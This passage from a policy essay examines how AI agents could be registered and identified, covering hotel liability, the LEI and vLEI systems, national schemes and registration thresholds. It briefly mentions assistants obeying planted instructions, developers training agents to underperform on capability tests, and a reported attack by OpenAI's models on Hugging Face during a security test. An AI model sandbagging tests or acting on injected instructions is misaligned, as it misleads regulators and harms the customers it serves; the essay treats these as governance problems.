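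The result could change if the hotel had checked the agent. If the agent's credential limited it to booking four rooms, the hotel would have known that the travel company did not expect an order for 40, and would be much less likely to get paid. A hotel that never looked at the credential could say it didn't know about the limit. So checking an agent can weaken a hotel's legal position, which could discourage hotels from checking.

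Hotels may not keep this advantage of ignorance, because the Model Law also covers what the other party "could reasonably be expected to have known". If most hotels start reading agents' credentials, a court could treat a hotel that carelessly failed to do so as if it had known what they showed. Something close to a duty to check might then develop through ordinary disputes, without any statute on agents. The Model Law doesn't prevent such a statute either, since it doesn't affect other disclosure rules.

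Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on these points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of May. Standard terms are less useful to a hotel that receives a single order from an unfamiliar agent.

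### A duty to check, and protection for services that do

A legislature could require services to check the agents they deal with. Hadfield would require this of anyone who deals with an agent, while Chan and colleagues would require it only of certain services where an agent can do serious harm. The narrower duty seems more practical because banks, unlike corner shops, already identify their customers.

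Any such law has to specify what services must do when an agent passes for a human. If the duty applied only to services that knew they were dealing with an agent, they would have a reason not to find out. If it applied whether or not they knew, a cautious service might demand identification from every visitor, and people who have never used an agent would lose their privacy. A compromise would be to require a check only when an agent identifies itself or shows obvious signs of automation. This would miss well-disguised agents, which most shops couldn't detect anyway.

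The law could also reward services that check agents. US law on wire transfers offers a precedent. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can usually treat a payment order as the customer's even if a thief sent it. The customer can sometimes shift the loss back to the bank by showing that the thief did not gain access through the customer. Card payments work similarly when a shop authenticates the buyer.

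For agents, a comparable rule might let a hotel treat an order as the operator's if the hotel had verified the agent's credential and stayed within its limits. The hotel would lose this protection if it accepted a booking for 40 rooms on a credential that allowed four. Hotels would no longer benefit from not checking, because a hotel that read and followed the credential would be better off than one that never looked.

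Protection moves losses to somebody else, though, and it matters who bears them. It is reasonable for an operator to bear the loss if it carelessly lost control of a secret key. It is less reasonable for a customer to bear it because their assistant followed a planted instruction, since the customer had little chance of preventing that. If an issuer gave a credential to a fraudster after a sloppy check, the issuer should probably bear the loss.

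### What a check is worth to a shop

Suppose an online shop with no duty to check agents receives 10,000 orders from them. Fraudsters place 0.3 percent of the orders, or 30, and each fraudulent order costs the shop $80. A check would stop half of those 30 orders and save the shop $1,200.

The check costs 2 cents an order, or $200 for 10,000 orders. It also wrongly refuses 2 percent of the honest buyers, about 199 people, and the shop loses about $997 at a profit of $5 each. Overall, the shop ends up $3 better off.

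The same sum for a single order is:

gain = *fqL* − *c* − (1 − *f*)*rm*

Here *f* is the share of orders that are fraudulent, *q* is the share of fraud the check stops, and *L* is the loss from each fraud. The cost of the check is *c*, the share of honest buyers it refuses is *r*, and the profit on an honest sale is *m*. With the shop's figures, the check saves 12 cents, costs 2 cents and loses about 10 cents in sales, so the gain is about zero.

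Most of the loss comes from refusing honest customers. The shop would gain 2 cents an order if the check were free, but 5 cents if the shop refused 1 percent of honest buyers instead of 2. It could achieve part of that reduction by asking the user to confirm a doubtful order instead of rejecting it. The fraud rate matters even more. At a fraud rate of 1 percent, the same check would be worth about 28 cents an order, and the shop would buy it without any encouragement from the law. This favors checking only the riskiest orders, such as expensive ones from new agents.

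Changing who pays for fraud changes the shop's choice, even if the check works exactly as before. The table gives the shop's expected cost per order in cents, including fraud, the price of the check and lost sales:

| Who pays for fraud | Without a check | With a check | Shop's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 24 | 24 | No real difference |
| Somebody else | 0 | 12 | Don't check |
| The shop, unless it checked | 24 | 12 | Check |
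| The shop, plus $40 to the victim of each fraud | 36 | 30 | Check |

When somebody else pays for fraud, the shop has no reason to spend anything on a check, however good it is. Protection from liability gives the shop a reason by making the check worth 12 cents to it. But the check stops no more fraud than before. The shop gains only because other people now bear the 12 cents of fraud that gets through, and the total cost is still 24 cents with or without the check. If the shop's own losses were the only harm, the law would be encouraging checks that achieve nothing overall.

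Fraud usually hurts other people too. Suppose each case costs the victim $40 in time and trouble, which the shop would normally ignore. Counting that loss, the check saves 6 cents more per order than it costs, though this leaves out what honest buyers lose when the check turns them away. If the shop had to compensate victims, it would have a reason to run the check to prevent their losses. Protecting the shop from liability if it runs the check would also encourage it to do so, but victims would have to recover their money elsewhere.

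Legal protection also creates a market for bad checks. If the law accepted a one-cent check that refused nobody and stopped no fraud, every shop would choose it over the check that works, because the shop's cost would fall from 12 cents an order to 1 cent. Legislators could set a minimum standard, but someone would have to test each product and keep the standard up to date.

They could instead make the issuer pay for any fraud that gets past its check. An issuer selling the useless check would then have to charge at least 25 cents an order, 1 cent for the check and 24 cents to cover the fraud. The better check would cost the shop 24 cents an order, 14 cents for the issuer's fee and 10 cents in lost sales. That is a cent less than the useless check, and the saving would be much larger if the issuer found a way to refuse fewer honest buyers.

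## The Legal Entity Identifier and recognition of registrations across borders

A hotel that traces an agent to its operator may find that the operator is a company in another country. National company registers differ in language, format and price, and two companies in different countries can share a name. Banks had similar trouble identifying each other when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Regulators couldn't quickly work out who stood to lose money, partly because each firm used its own names and codes for Lehman's many subsidiaries.

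Governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and digits that identifies a single company, fund or other organisation anywhere in the world. The LEI system could identify many of the companies that run AI agents, though it doesn't cover the agents themselves.

### Who runs the system and what a record holds

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, created the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) to run the system. GLEIF relies on local organisations to issue the codes, according to Ledger Insights' *RapidLEI unveils pilot for corporate verifiable credentials, vLEI*. A committee of regulators and central banks from many countries oversees GLEIF.

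To get a code, a company gives an issuer its legal name, its addresses and its number in the national company register. The issuer checks these against official records and publishes them in a database that anyone can search for free. The record also has fields for the company's parents. The code lapses unless the company pays the issuer to check the record again after a year. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but nobody has recently confirmed the details.

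The LEI system had 3,416,672 records from 40 issuers in August 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Of these, 3,157,150 belonged to organisations that still existed, and 1,195,418 had lapsed. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells codes, says that lapsed codes belong to organisations that are still operating, and that closed ones have a separate status. So about 38 percent of the existing organisations have an out-of-date record, and about 1.96 million have a current one. About 720,000 codes were lapsed in early 2022.

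GLEIF still gives its data an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100. The score comes from automated checks for problems like missing or inconsistent entries, and a lapsed code evidently doesn't count as a failure. A register of AI agents could earn the same score even if many of its operators had moved or changed their phone numbers.

Anyone can challenge an LEI record, and this feature would be worth copying in agent registries. In August, issuers closed 3,990 challenges and corrected the record in 2,750 of them. The average challenge took five days. A hotel that called the number listed for an agent and found it disconnected could report it in the same way.

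### How trading rules spread the code

Companies had little reason to get an LEI until regulators made it a condition of trading. From January 3, 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules barred investment firms from making reportable trades for a company without one. XBRL International's *LEI reaches 1 million mark* lists this "No LEI, No Trade" rule as one cause of a sharp rise in the number of LEIs.

Figures from ESMA support this explanation. Markets Media reported that issuers produced an average of 5,600 codes a month in 2016, but more than 100,000 a month in the three months before the rule took effect. The worldwide total rose from 550,000 in August 2017 to 1,097,000 in February 2018.

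Many companies still weren't ready two weeks before the deadline, so ESMA announced a concession. An investment firm could serve a client without a code if it first collected the documents it needed to apply on the client's behalf, and then applied immediately. Regulation Tomorrow (2018) reported that the concession lasted six months and that ESMA saw no need to extend it. This is a useful precedent for agents, because a booking platform or payment company could register its small customers in the same way.

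The code has since spread well beyond share trading. LEI Worldwide (2026), using GLEIF data, lists at least 307 rules and proposals that require, request or accept the code, including 122 in the EU and 60 in the United States.

But a rule that gets companies to register doesn't necessarily get them to renew. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports an overall renewal rate of 57.1 percent for that quarter. LEI Worldwide thinks almost none of the companies with lapsed codes let them lapse on purpose, which is plausible, since the fee is small. Many of them probably needed a code for one transaction and then forgot about it. A law on AI agents could avoid this by requiring services to check that an entry is current, not just that it exists.

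### The signed version and its use for agents

An LEI is public, so a fraudster can quote another organisation's. GLEIF therefore developed the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, which combines the code with a signed credential. GLEIF's *Trustless Cross-border Data Validation* (2025) explains that the vLEI lets a recipient authenticate both the organisation and the people who represent it.

The credentials form a chain. GLEIF approves an issuer, which gives a credential to a company after checking the identity of the people who will act for it. The company can then give credentials to its staff. Extending the chain to an agent would take one more signature. A hotel's software could then follow the signatures back to GLEIF without knowing anything about the company's home country.

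In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Alexandre Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, argues for this use. Kech writes that the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do, but businesses cannot prove at machine speed which organisation is behind an agent and who authorised it. GLEIF would benefit if businesses adopted its credential for this, but the argument is sound on the question of identity.

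GLEIF (2026) acknowledges in a discussion paper on payments that agents may work in groups and exist only briefly, so companies may have to issue and revoke the agents' credentials "on the fly". A system that needs an outside issuer at every step might not keep up. This is a reason to let each company sign its own agents' credentials and have an outside party check only the company.

Using the vLEI for AI agents is still mainly a proposal. GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested the vLEI in Project Aperta, a prototype for sharing financial data across borders. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that commercial banks and financial technology firms took part, and that GLEIF sees AI agents as a possible later use.

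The LEI also leaves out many operators, because individuals can get one only when acting as a business. Someone who runs an agent for personal errands would need another identifier.

### What governments have said about agent identity

Singapore has some of the most detailed official guidance on agents. It launched its framework on January 22, 2026, and compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media authority, revised the framework in May.

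IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can check cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. The agent's permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and never exceed those of the person who granted them. In one case study, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a new credential for each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can open and the largest total it can transfer, and the hardware blocks anything else.

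IMDA also advises organisations to issue and track all agent identities from a central system. This is an internal inventory, so a foreign hotel couldn't search it, and the guidance on identity doesn't cover registrations made abroad. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems struggle when an agent acts for several users or starts sub-agents.

Estonia plans an official register and decided in June to create "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or other organisations, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). For example, a user could let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a limit. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), an account by a former Estonian official, explains that the plan only extends the country's existing system for letting one party act for another, although some newspapers took it as a grant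 of legal rights to AI.

By October, Estonia had narrowed its plan so that only individuals could register at first, with one agent each. Leaving out companies is roughly the opposite of the LEI's approach. Authorities could look up the person behind a code in a shared register. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings that the scheme could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on November 12.

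China has made the most direct proposal on recognition between countries. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator proposed the initiative in July. Forkast reports that its ten points include digital identity and mutual recognition, and connects them to a Chinese technical standard for agents' identity codes and credentials. Forkast sees the initiative as an effort to export Chinese standards to countries that have not yet adopted Western ones.

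The United States also wants to lead on standards, but through industry. NIST supports standards and protocols that companies develop, along with research on agent identity. The ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, announced that it had set up a group in July to develop frameworks for trust and identity covering both people and agents. None of these initiatives obliges one country to accept another's registrations.

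### What mutual recognition requires

The EU already has mutual recognition of people's electronic identities. Under its 2014 eIDAS regulation, someone with an Estonian digital identity card can use it to log in to a public service in Portugal. Before a country's scheme can qualify, the government must describe it to the other member states, which can review it. The European Commission then publishes the scheme on a list, and the other countries have a year to start accepting it.

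Each scheme has an assurance level of "low", "substantial" or "high", depending on how carefully the issuer checks people and how hard it is to misuse the login. A public service that requires "substantial" must accept foreign identities at that level or above, but it can refuse "low" ones. If a breach makes a scheme unreliable, its government must suspend the affected part and tell the other governments. A government may have to pay for damage if it intentionally or negligently failed in its duties.

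All schemes send a minimum set of data in a common format. For a company, this set must include its legal name and a unique identifier. The LEI is one of the optional items.

Registers of agents would need common fields, graded checks, outside review, a way to suspend a bad register and a rule on who pays for its mistakes. They would be starting almost from nothing. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that Europe built its identity systems for humans and organisations, and calls for separate infrastructure for agents.

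The EU also had advantages that the rest of the world lacks. One regulation binds all its members, and one court interprets it. Without a shared treaty, each pair of countries would need its own agreement, so four countries would need six agreements and 50 would need 1,225.

Recognizing an identity doesn't grant permission to do anything in particular. An Estonian who logs in to a Portuguese pension service still has to qualify for a pension. Brazil could likewise accept Singapore's verification of who runs an agent and still apply its own rules to what the agent does.

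### One agent in four countries

Suppose a Singaporean travel company licenses a booking agent from a US developer and runs it on rented servers in Dublin. A customer in Recife, Brazil, asks for four rooms at a hotel in Salvador, but the agent reserves 40. The hotel wants to find someone who can cancel the extra 36.

With one global registry, the travel company registers once, with any approved issuer, and the agent presents a credential that leads to the entry. The hotel finds the company's legal name, address and Singaporean registration number in one search. If the registry works like the LEI's, it won't list the developer or the servers, but the hotel doesn't need that information to cancel the rooms.

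Governments would struggle to agree on who could remove an entry from a global agent registry. They could agree on the LEI partly because it records routine facts and gives nobody the power to shut down a business. If removing an entry stopped an agent everywhere, as with the off-switch in Hadfield's proposal, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and China would each want control over removals. A global registry is therefore much more realistic for recording names and addresses than for making decisions about conduct.

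Under **mutual recognition**, the company registers in Singapore, and Brazil treats the entry as if it were Brazilian. Singapore would first have to create a public register, since its framework recommends only internal ones. Brazil would also have to be satisfied with how Singapore checks applicants. The company would have only one entry to maintain, which suits a small operator.

The two governments would also need a rule on which country counts as home. The operator's country is the best choice because someone there can change the agent's instructions or switch it off. The developer's country is a weaker choice because the US developer may know little about how the company uses the agent. The servers' location is also weaker because the company could move them from Dublin to another country in an afternoon.

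If companies must register wherever their agents do business, the company registers in Brazil because it has a customer there. The hotel can use a register in its own language, and Brazil can insist on a local representative who accepts court papers. The EU similarly requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to register in its database before they sell in the EU.

If the company had customers in 30 countries and had to update its entry in each one four times a year, it would file 120 updates a year instead of four. It would probably stop serving the smaller countries because of the expense. It may also not know where it is doing business, because a Brazilian customer can book from an airport in Lisbon, or the agent can hire another company's agent abroad.

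| Design | The company's entries | What the hotel relies on | Who can bar the agent from Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global registry | One | A shared public database | The global registrar, if governments give it that power |
| Mutual recognition | One, in Singapore | Singapore's checks | Singapore, and Brazil if the agreement lets it refuse entries |
| Registration where the agent does business | One in each country with customers | Brazil's own register | Brazil |

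Combining the designs would avoid some of these problems. The travel company could prove its identity once, through a global code such as the LEI, and each country where it has customers could attach its own conditions to that code. Brazil could then bar the agent without asking Singapore to do anything, and the company wouldn't have to prove its identity in 30 different ways.

### Conflicting duties and data that can't travel

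Countries would first have to agree on whom an entry names. The EU's database mainly lists providers, so for this agent it would probably name the US developer. Singapore's framework focuses on the organisation that deploys the agent, here the travel company. Estonia's code would lead to the person the agent acts for, here the customer in Recife. If countries recognised each other's entries without agreeing on this, the hotel could look up the same agent in all three systems and get three different names.

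Countries also disagree about what should be public. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' owners to the general public, because the rule interfered too much with the owners' privacy. A public register of agents would face the same objection when the operator is an individual. Registries can share a company's name and registration number across borders fairly freely, but a contact person's name and mobile number are personal data.

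The agent's logs are more sensitive because they contain the customer's name and travel plans. They are in Dublin, so the Irish hosting firm must follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, even though the travel company and the customer are outside the EU. The firm can send personal data outside the EU only if the European Commission has found the destination's law adequate, or under other safeguards such as standard contract terms. An order from a foreign authority doesn't by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it.

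If a Brazilian registrar ordered the Dublin firm to hand over the logs, it might therefore get nothing. The travel company, as the firm's customer, can normally retrieve its own logs under their contract. Investigators would usually do better to ask the operator, which is another reason for the entry to name the operator rather than the host.

Rules on keeping records can also conflict. Suppose Brazil required operators to keep logs for five years, and the travel company also served customers in France. The GDPR would apply to the company's handling of those customers' data, and the company would have to delete what it no longer needed. A legal duty to keep data is a valid reason under the GDPR only if the duty comes from EU or member state law. The company might have to separate its logs by customer, which is difficult when one agent makes a group booking for people from both countries.

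### Choosing the laxest registry

Under mutual recognition, an operator could set up a subsidiary in whichever country had the weakest checks and use that registration everywhere. Shipowners have long done something similar by registering vessels in countries with which they have little connection. Other countries respond by inspecting foreign ships in their ports, more often if ships under the same flag have a bad record. If the agreement allowed it, Brazil could likewise demand extra proof from agents registered in a country whose entries often turned out to be false.

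The LEI system also lets companies choose among issuers, but GLEIF publishes quality grades for all of them. In August 2026, two of the 40 issuers fell below GLEIF's required level, and only 22 reached the higher "expected" level. Publishing grades is helpful, though the grades depend on what the grader measures.

Requiring agents to register in each country where they do business removes most of the benefit of a lax registry, because registering elsewhere doesn't let an agent do business in Brazil. The operator could still register through a Brazilian shell company with no money. The LEI would only help to a limited extent in finding the real owner. Only about 4 percent of LEI records (141,155 of 3.4 million) list a parent company, although many of the others have no parent to list. Brazil could also ask for insurance or a deposit at registration, so that the hotel could recover its losses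 even if the company behind the agent had no assets.

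## Who would have to register and what the record would hold

A law requiring registration would have to specify which agents need an entry and what the entry must contain. Existing schemes and proposals differ on both points, mostly because their designers were trying to solve different problems.

| Scheme | What it registers | Who registers | What triggers it | Who can read the record | Who checks | If someone doesn't comply |
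|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs (research proposal) | Each instance | The deployer | A service asks for an ID | Services the agent contacts | Services check the signature | Services may refuse or slow down the agent |
| Hadfield's proposal | Each agent | The accountable person or company | Online transactions | The public | Whoever deals with the agent looks for an entry | Nobody may lawfully deal with the agent |
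| AI Agent Index | 30 products | Outside researchers | Autonomy, prominence and general use | The public | A second researcher | A blank field |
| EU high-risk database | AI systems, and public bodies' use of them | Providers and public bodies | A use on the Act's list | The public, except for police and border entries | National authorities supervise providers | A fine |
| India's trading rules | Each algorithm | The broker | A commercial algorithm, or a home-made one above ten orders a second | The exchange and the broker | The exchange | The exchange can stop the orders |
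| EU trading rules | Firms that trade by algorithm, with a code for each algorithm | The investment firm | Any algorithmic trading | Regulators | Regulators, when they ask for details | A fine or suspension |
| Know-your-agent services | Companies and their agents | The company behind the agent | The company applies | Services that receive the credential | The identity firm | No credential |
| Visa and Mastercard | Shopping agents | The agent platform | The platform applies | Shops | The card network | No payment tokens |
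| Amazon's terms | Nothing, but agents must identify themselves | The agent's developer | Entering the store | Amazon | Amazon | A block or a lawsuit |
| Legal Entity Identifier | Organisations | The organisation | Trading and reporting rules | The public | The issuer, against official records | Investment firms can't trade for it |

India's scheme is closer to licensing than to registration. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), the circular that set it up, requires a broker to get the exchange's permission before offering an algorithm and to get approval again for any change.

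The EU relies on fines. A provider that neglects its duties can owe up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the relevant articles. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The list of fines refers to the duties of high-risk providers but doesn't mention the separate duty to register a system that the provider considers exempt. The penalty for failing to register such a system may depend on national law.

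### Thresholds that look at the model

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train the model underneath the agent. New York sets its threshold for developers at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is easy to state, and a developer knows the model's total before release, but that total is a poor guide to what an agent does, because the same model can suggest recipes for one operator and pay invoices for another. Developers can stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by having several small models share the work. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly because better training methods keep making small models more capable.

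A capability threshold uses test results, which are closer to what regulators care about, but it probably becomes outdated faster than the alternatives. The model registry that Hadfield and co-authors proposed in 2023 would have set its threshold slightly above GPT-4, and many ordinary models would exceed that threshold today. A developer could also stay below the threshold by having the agent tested without its tools and adding them afterwards, or by training it to do badly on the test.

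### Autonomy

Autonomy is the obvious thing to measure in an agent, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that the field has no standard way to measure it. The paper warns that regulators may therefore treat an agent that follows a fixed workflow like one that acts independently.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by how much they leave to the user. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 2 the user and agent share it, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

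The paper proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and evidence of how it behaves. To find the agent's level, testers would run it on a set of tasks without user involvement, then add involvement until it reached a required success rate. A registration law could use this scale and require registration from level 4 up.

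One problem is that an agent can get a low level for two different reasons. Its designers may have wanted it to stop for approval, or it may be bad at finishing the job alone. In the second case, the next model upgrade could make it a level 5 agent without anyone changing its design. Operators could also avoid the threshold by adding an approval button that users click without reading. The paper warns about such rubber-stamping and notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

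The levels themselves should age well because they describe the user's role rather than a technology. Individual certificates will date faster, since a new tool or working environment can invalidate one. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though perhaps faster for a small change.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent, regardless of what the agent could do if left alone. At its middle level, people supervise the agent and can interrupt it or reverse its actions. Above that, the agent works by itself once authorised. Permission is easier to check than autonomy because an inspector can look at the settings, but the operator can change them back afterwards.

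The threshold matters as much as the scale. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues required only level 2, and in practice they checked whether an agent could reliably make three tool calls by itself. That works for an index that also filters by prominence, but as a legal threshold it would cover almost every agent on sale.

### What the agent is for and what it does

A threshold based on intended use, like the EU's, depends on what the provider says the product is for. Providers can avoid it by consistently excluding the listed uses, and the list becomes outdated whenever people find new uses for agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest a stricter version, under which agents might need specialised training before working in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, much as people need an occupational licence.

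One of Hadfield and Koh's options would apply registration itself much more broadly, to any agent that enters into a contract or transaction. This rule has no numerical threshold to update, but it covers some very small cases. An email assistant that answers a plumber's quote with "Yes, Tuesday is fine" may have made a contract.

Activity rate measures how much an agent does in a given time. India's limit of ten orders applies to each exchange and each calendar second, according to Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*, a broker's guide. So a program could send ten orders at the end of one second and ten more at the start of the next, for a total of 20 in perhaps a fifth of a second, without exceeding the limit. It could also split its orders between two exchanges. A rate limit becomes outdated at a moderate pace, as faster software makes once-unusual speeds normal.

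A threshold based on transaction value reflects the money at stake, but operators can stay below it by splitting a large purchase into small ones, unless someone adds them up. It also misses harm that has no price, such as a leaked file. At 3 percent annual inflation, a €10,000 threshold loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years.

A better version would count the money an agent is authorized to commit without a person's approval, whether or not the agent spends it. An operator could then avoid registration only by putting an enforceable cap on the agent, which regulators should welcome. Avishka Wickramaratna's 2026 proposal for "registered AI entities", which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes, already includes a similar record of each entity's authority. This "permission envelope" contains the entity's spending limits, the assets it may handle, its right to delegate and an expiry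 date.

An operator's size indicates whether it can afford the paperwork. New York's law sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. A company can get around this kind of rule by running its agents through a small subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole corporate group. Inflation will slowly make the threshold outdated, but agents may do so faster by letting a company with three employees do work that used to take 300.

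Any single cutoff also gives agents just inside it full duties and those just outside it none. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes tiers instead in *Agents, Inc.* (2026). According to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI*, basic registration gives an agent only a unique identifier. Standard registration adds its function, its responsible deployer, its access to data and its autonomy class, and gives the deployer legal protection in return. Full registration adds a surety bond (money set aside to pay claims) and a procedure for disputes. The legal protection gives deployers a reason to register, but people harmed by an agent might then be able to claim less.

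### Three agents, eight thresholds

Suppose a teacher's personal email assistant, built on one of the largest language models, sorts messages and drafts replies that the teacher edits and sends. The travel company's booking agent uses the same model and contacts the customer only when it gets stuck. Nobody has capped its spending, and its mistaken order for 40 rooms comes to €6,000. A fund manager with $900 million in revenue runs a trading agent built on a small model trained on market data. It sends 200 orders a second to one exchange, many worth over €10,000, while a trader watches.

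| Threshold | Email assistant | Booking agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Register | Register | Exempt |
| Model passes a test of general office work | Register | Register | Exempt |
| Autonomy level 4 or above | Exempt | Register | Register |
| Intended use on the EU's list | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than ten actions a second at one service | Exempt | Exempt | Register |
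| A transaction above €10,000 | Exempt | Exempt | Register |
| Operator with over $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Register |
| Authority to commit over €1,000 without approval | Exempt | Register | Register |

The two thresholds based on the model would register the teacher's drafting tool but exempt the trading agent that moves a fund's money. The rate, value and size thresholds would cover the trading agent but not the agent that books 40 rooms. Only the autonomy and authority thresholds would cover both of these agents, which can run up a large bill unaided, and still exempt the teacher's tool.

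The two thresholds give different results once the teacher turns on automatic sending. The assistant might reach level 4 that evening, and very few teachers would think to tell a registrar. Under the authority threshold, it stays exempt as long as it can't commit more than €1,000. That seems better for a household, though an assistant that can send email can still leak a class's medical records. A law could address this by requiring the company that supplies the assistant to register it, as India does with brokers.

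A new entry for the trading agent would mostly duplicate what financial regulators already hold, at least in Europe. A general register could accept the existing notification instead.

### Operators, types or instances

The size of a register depends far more on what counts as one entry than on the threshold. If 10,000 operators each ran 50 types of agent, and each type started 1,000 instances a day, a register of operators would have 10,000 records and a register of types would have 500,000. A register of instances would gain 500 million records a day, or about 180 billion a year, compared with 3.4 million in the whole LEI system.

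Computers could store a record of every operator, type and instance, but people couldn't check them all. If a check takes ten minutes, one person could check the operators in about a year, and 50 people could check the types in the same time. Checking the instances would take about 18 million people working full time. Updates would add more work, because 500,000 types that each change once a month produce six million updates a year.

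The operator's record shows who is responsible, the type's record shows which product has the fault, and the instance's record shows what happened in one session. The unit also determines how much a registrar shuts down at once. Striking off one operator in this example would stop 50,000 instances a day, including those of 49 types that may not be faulty. Using single actions as the unit is probably infeasible. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could feasibly link every mouse click to an agent, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions.

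The most workable arrangement is for the register to list operators and agent types, and for operators to keep the records of individual instances. Each instance would carry a type code and a session code, as in the academic ID proposal. In this arrangement the codes would also be signed with a key listed in the register, so a hotel could ask the operator about the session it dealt with.

An operator might alter its logs after an incident. To discourage this, it could send the register a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs. If it later changed a line, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. The register would receive 10,000 fingerprints a day instead of 500 million records. However, a fingerprint can't show that the operator logged everything.

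A register that lists agents by type would have to define what counts as one type. A trip planner may use one agent for flights, another for hotels and a third for payment. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the EU's draft guidelines would treat such a combination as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk, if each part's output influences the decisions. A register could follow that rule where one operator runs all the parts. If the payment agent belongs to another company, it needs its own entry, because otherwise anyone tracing a payment would be led to the wrong company.

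Changing the model an agent runs on should not make it a new type, or operators would be registering constantly. Keeping the existing entry and recording the date of the change is simpler. A new purpose, or a large increase in what the agent may spend, is a better reason to require a new registration.

### A minimal record

A registrar can test each proposed field by asking what someone would need it for after something has gone wrong. This draft has ten fields:

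| Field | Record | Access | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's legal name, company number and address for court papers (a code for individuals) | Operator | Public | Who is responsible, and where can I sue? |
| Contact for urgent problems and tracing requests | Operator | Public | Who can cancel the rooms or find the session? |
| Who verified the operator, how and when | Operator | Public | Can I rely on this entry? |
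| Type code and public key | Type | Public | Did this agent really send the request? |
| Status, with the time of each change | Type | Public | Was the agent registered when it acted? |
| Name and address of an individual operator | Operator | Restricted | Who is behind the code? |
| Person who can stop the agent, and a deputy | Type | Restricted | Whom does the registrar call if the public contact doesn't answer? |
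| Underlying model and its supplier, with dates | Type | Restricted | Could other operators' agents have the same fault? |
| Permissions and spending limits, with dates | Type | Restricted | Did the operator allow this action? |
| Where the logs are, how long they last, and the daily fingerprints | Operator | Restricted | Where is the evidence, and has anyone changed it? |

The contact for tracing requests may be the most useful field. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence after an incident is usually split between different parties. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during the security test of summer 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The paper calls for a way for victims to send what they saw to the responsible vendor, which would quickly match it to the session that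 caused it. Agents then wouldn't all have to announce their operators all the time, but the victim would have to know where to send the request.

For the EU's database, the European Commission's edition of the AI Act also requires the name and contact details of the person who is responsible for registering the system and has authority to represent the company. That person may be a lawyer who has never used the product, but in an overnight emergency a registrar needs to reach an engineer who can switch it off.

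*Law at the Speed of AI*, which promotes its own registry protocol, favours a "name-blind" record, in keeping with privacy laws that have reduced the personal details in public registers. This is a good rule for individuals. Estonia's planned codes have a similar aim. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that people could let an agent act for them without handing over their entire digital identity. But companies' names are already in public registers, so hiding them would protect very little, and the hotel would have to go to court to find out whom to contact.

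Access to the permissions is restricted because a hotel that could look up an agent's spending limit might raise its price to match. The agent's credential could confirm to the hotel that an order is within the limit without giving the figure. The registrar keeps the dated history in case the operator later claims that the limit was lower.

The draft leaves out the user's name and the task, to protect privacy and because the operator already has both. It also leaves out test results, which help people choose an agent but not trace one.

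Whether to record past incidents is harder to decide. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that breaks one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. They cite economic research suggesting that records let future trading partners punish bad behaviour, but that long histories can also send all the business to a few established agents and shut out newcomers. The status field is a reasonable compromise. It would show that the registrar suspended the booking agent for nine days in March, and the registrar could delete that line once the deadline for legal claims had passed.
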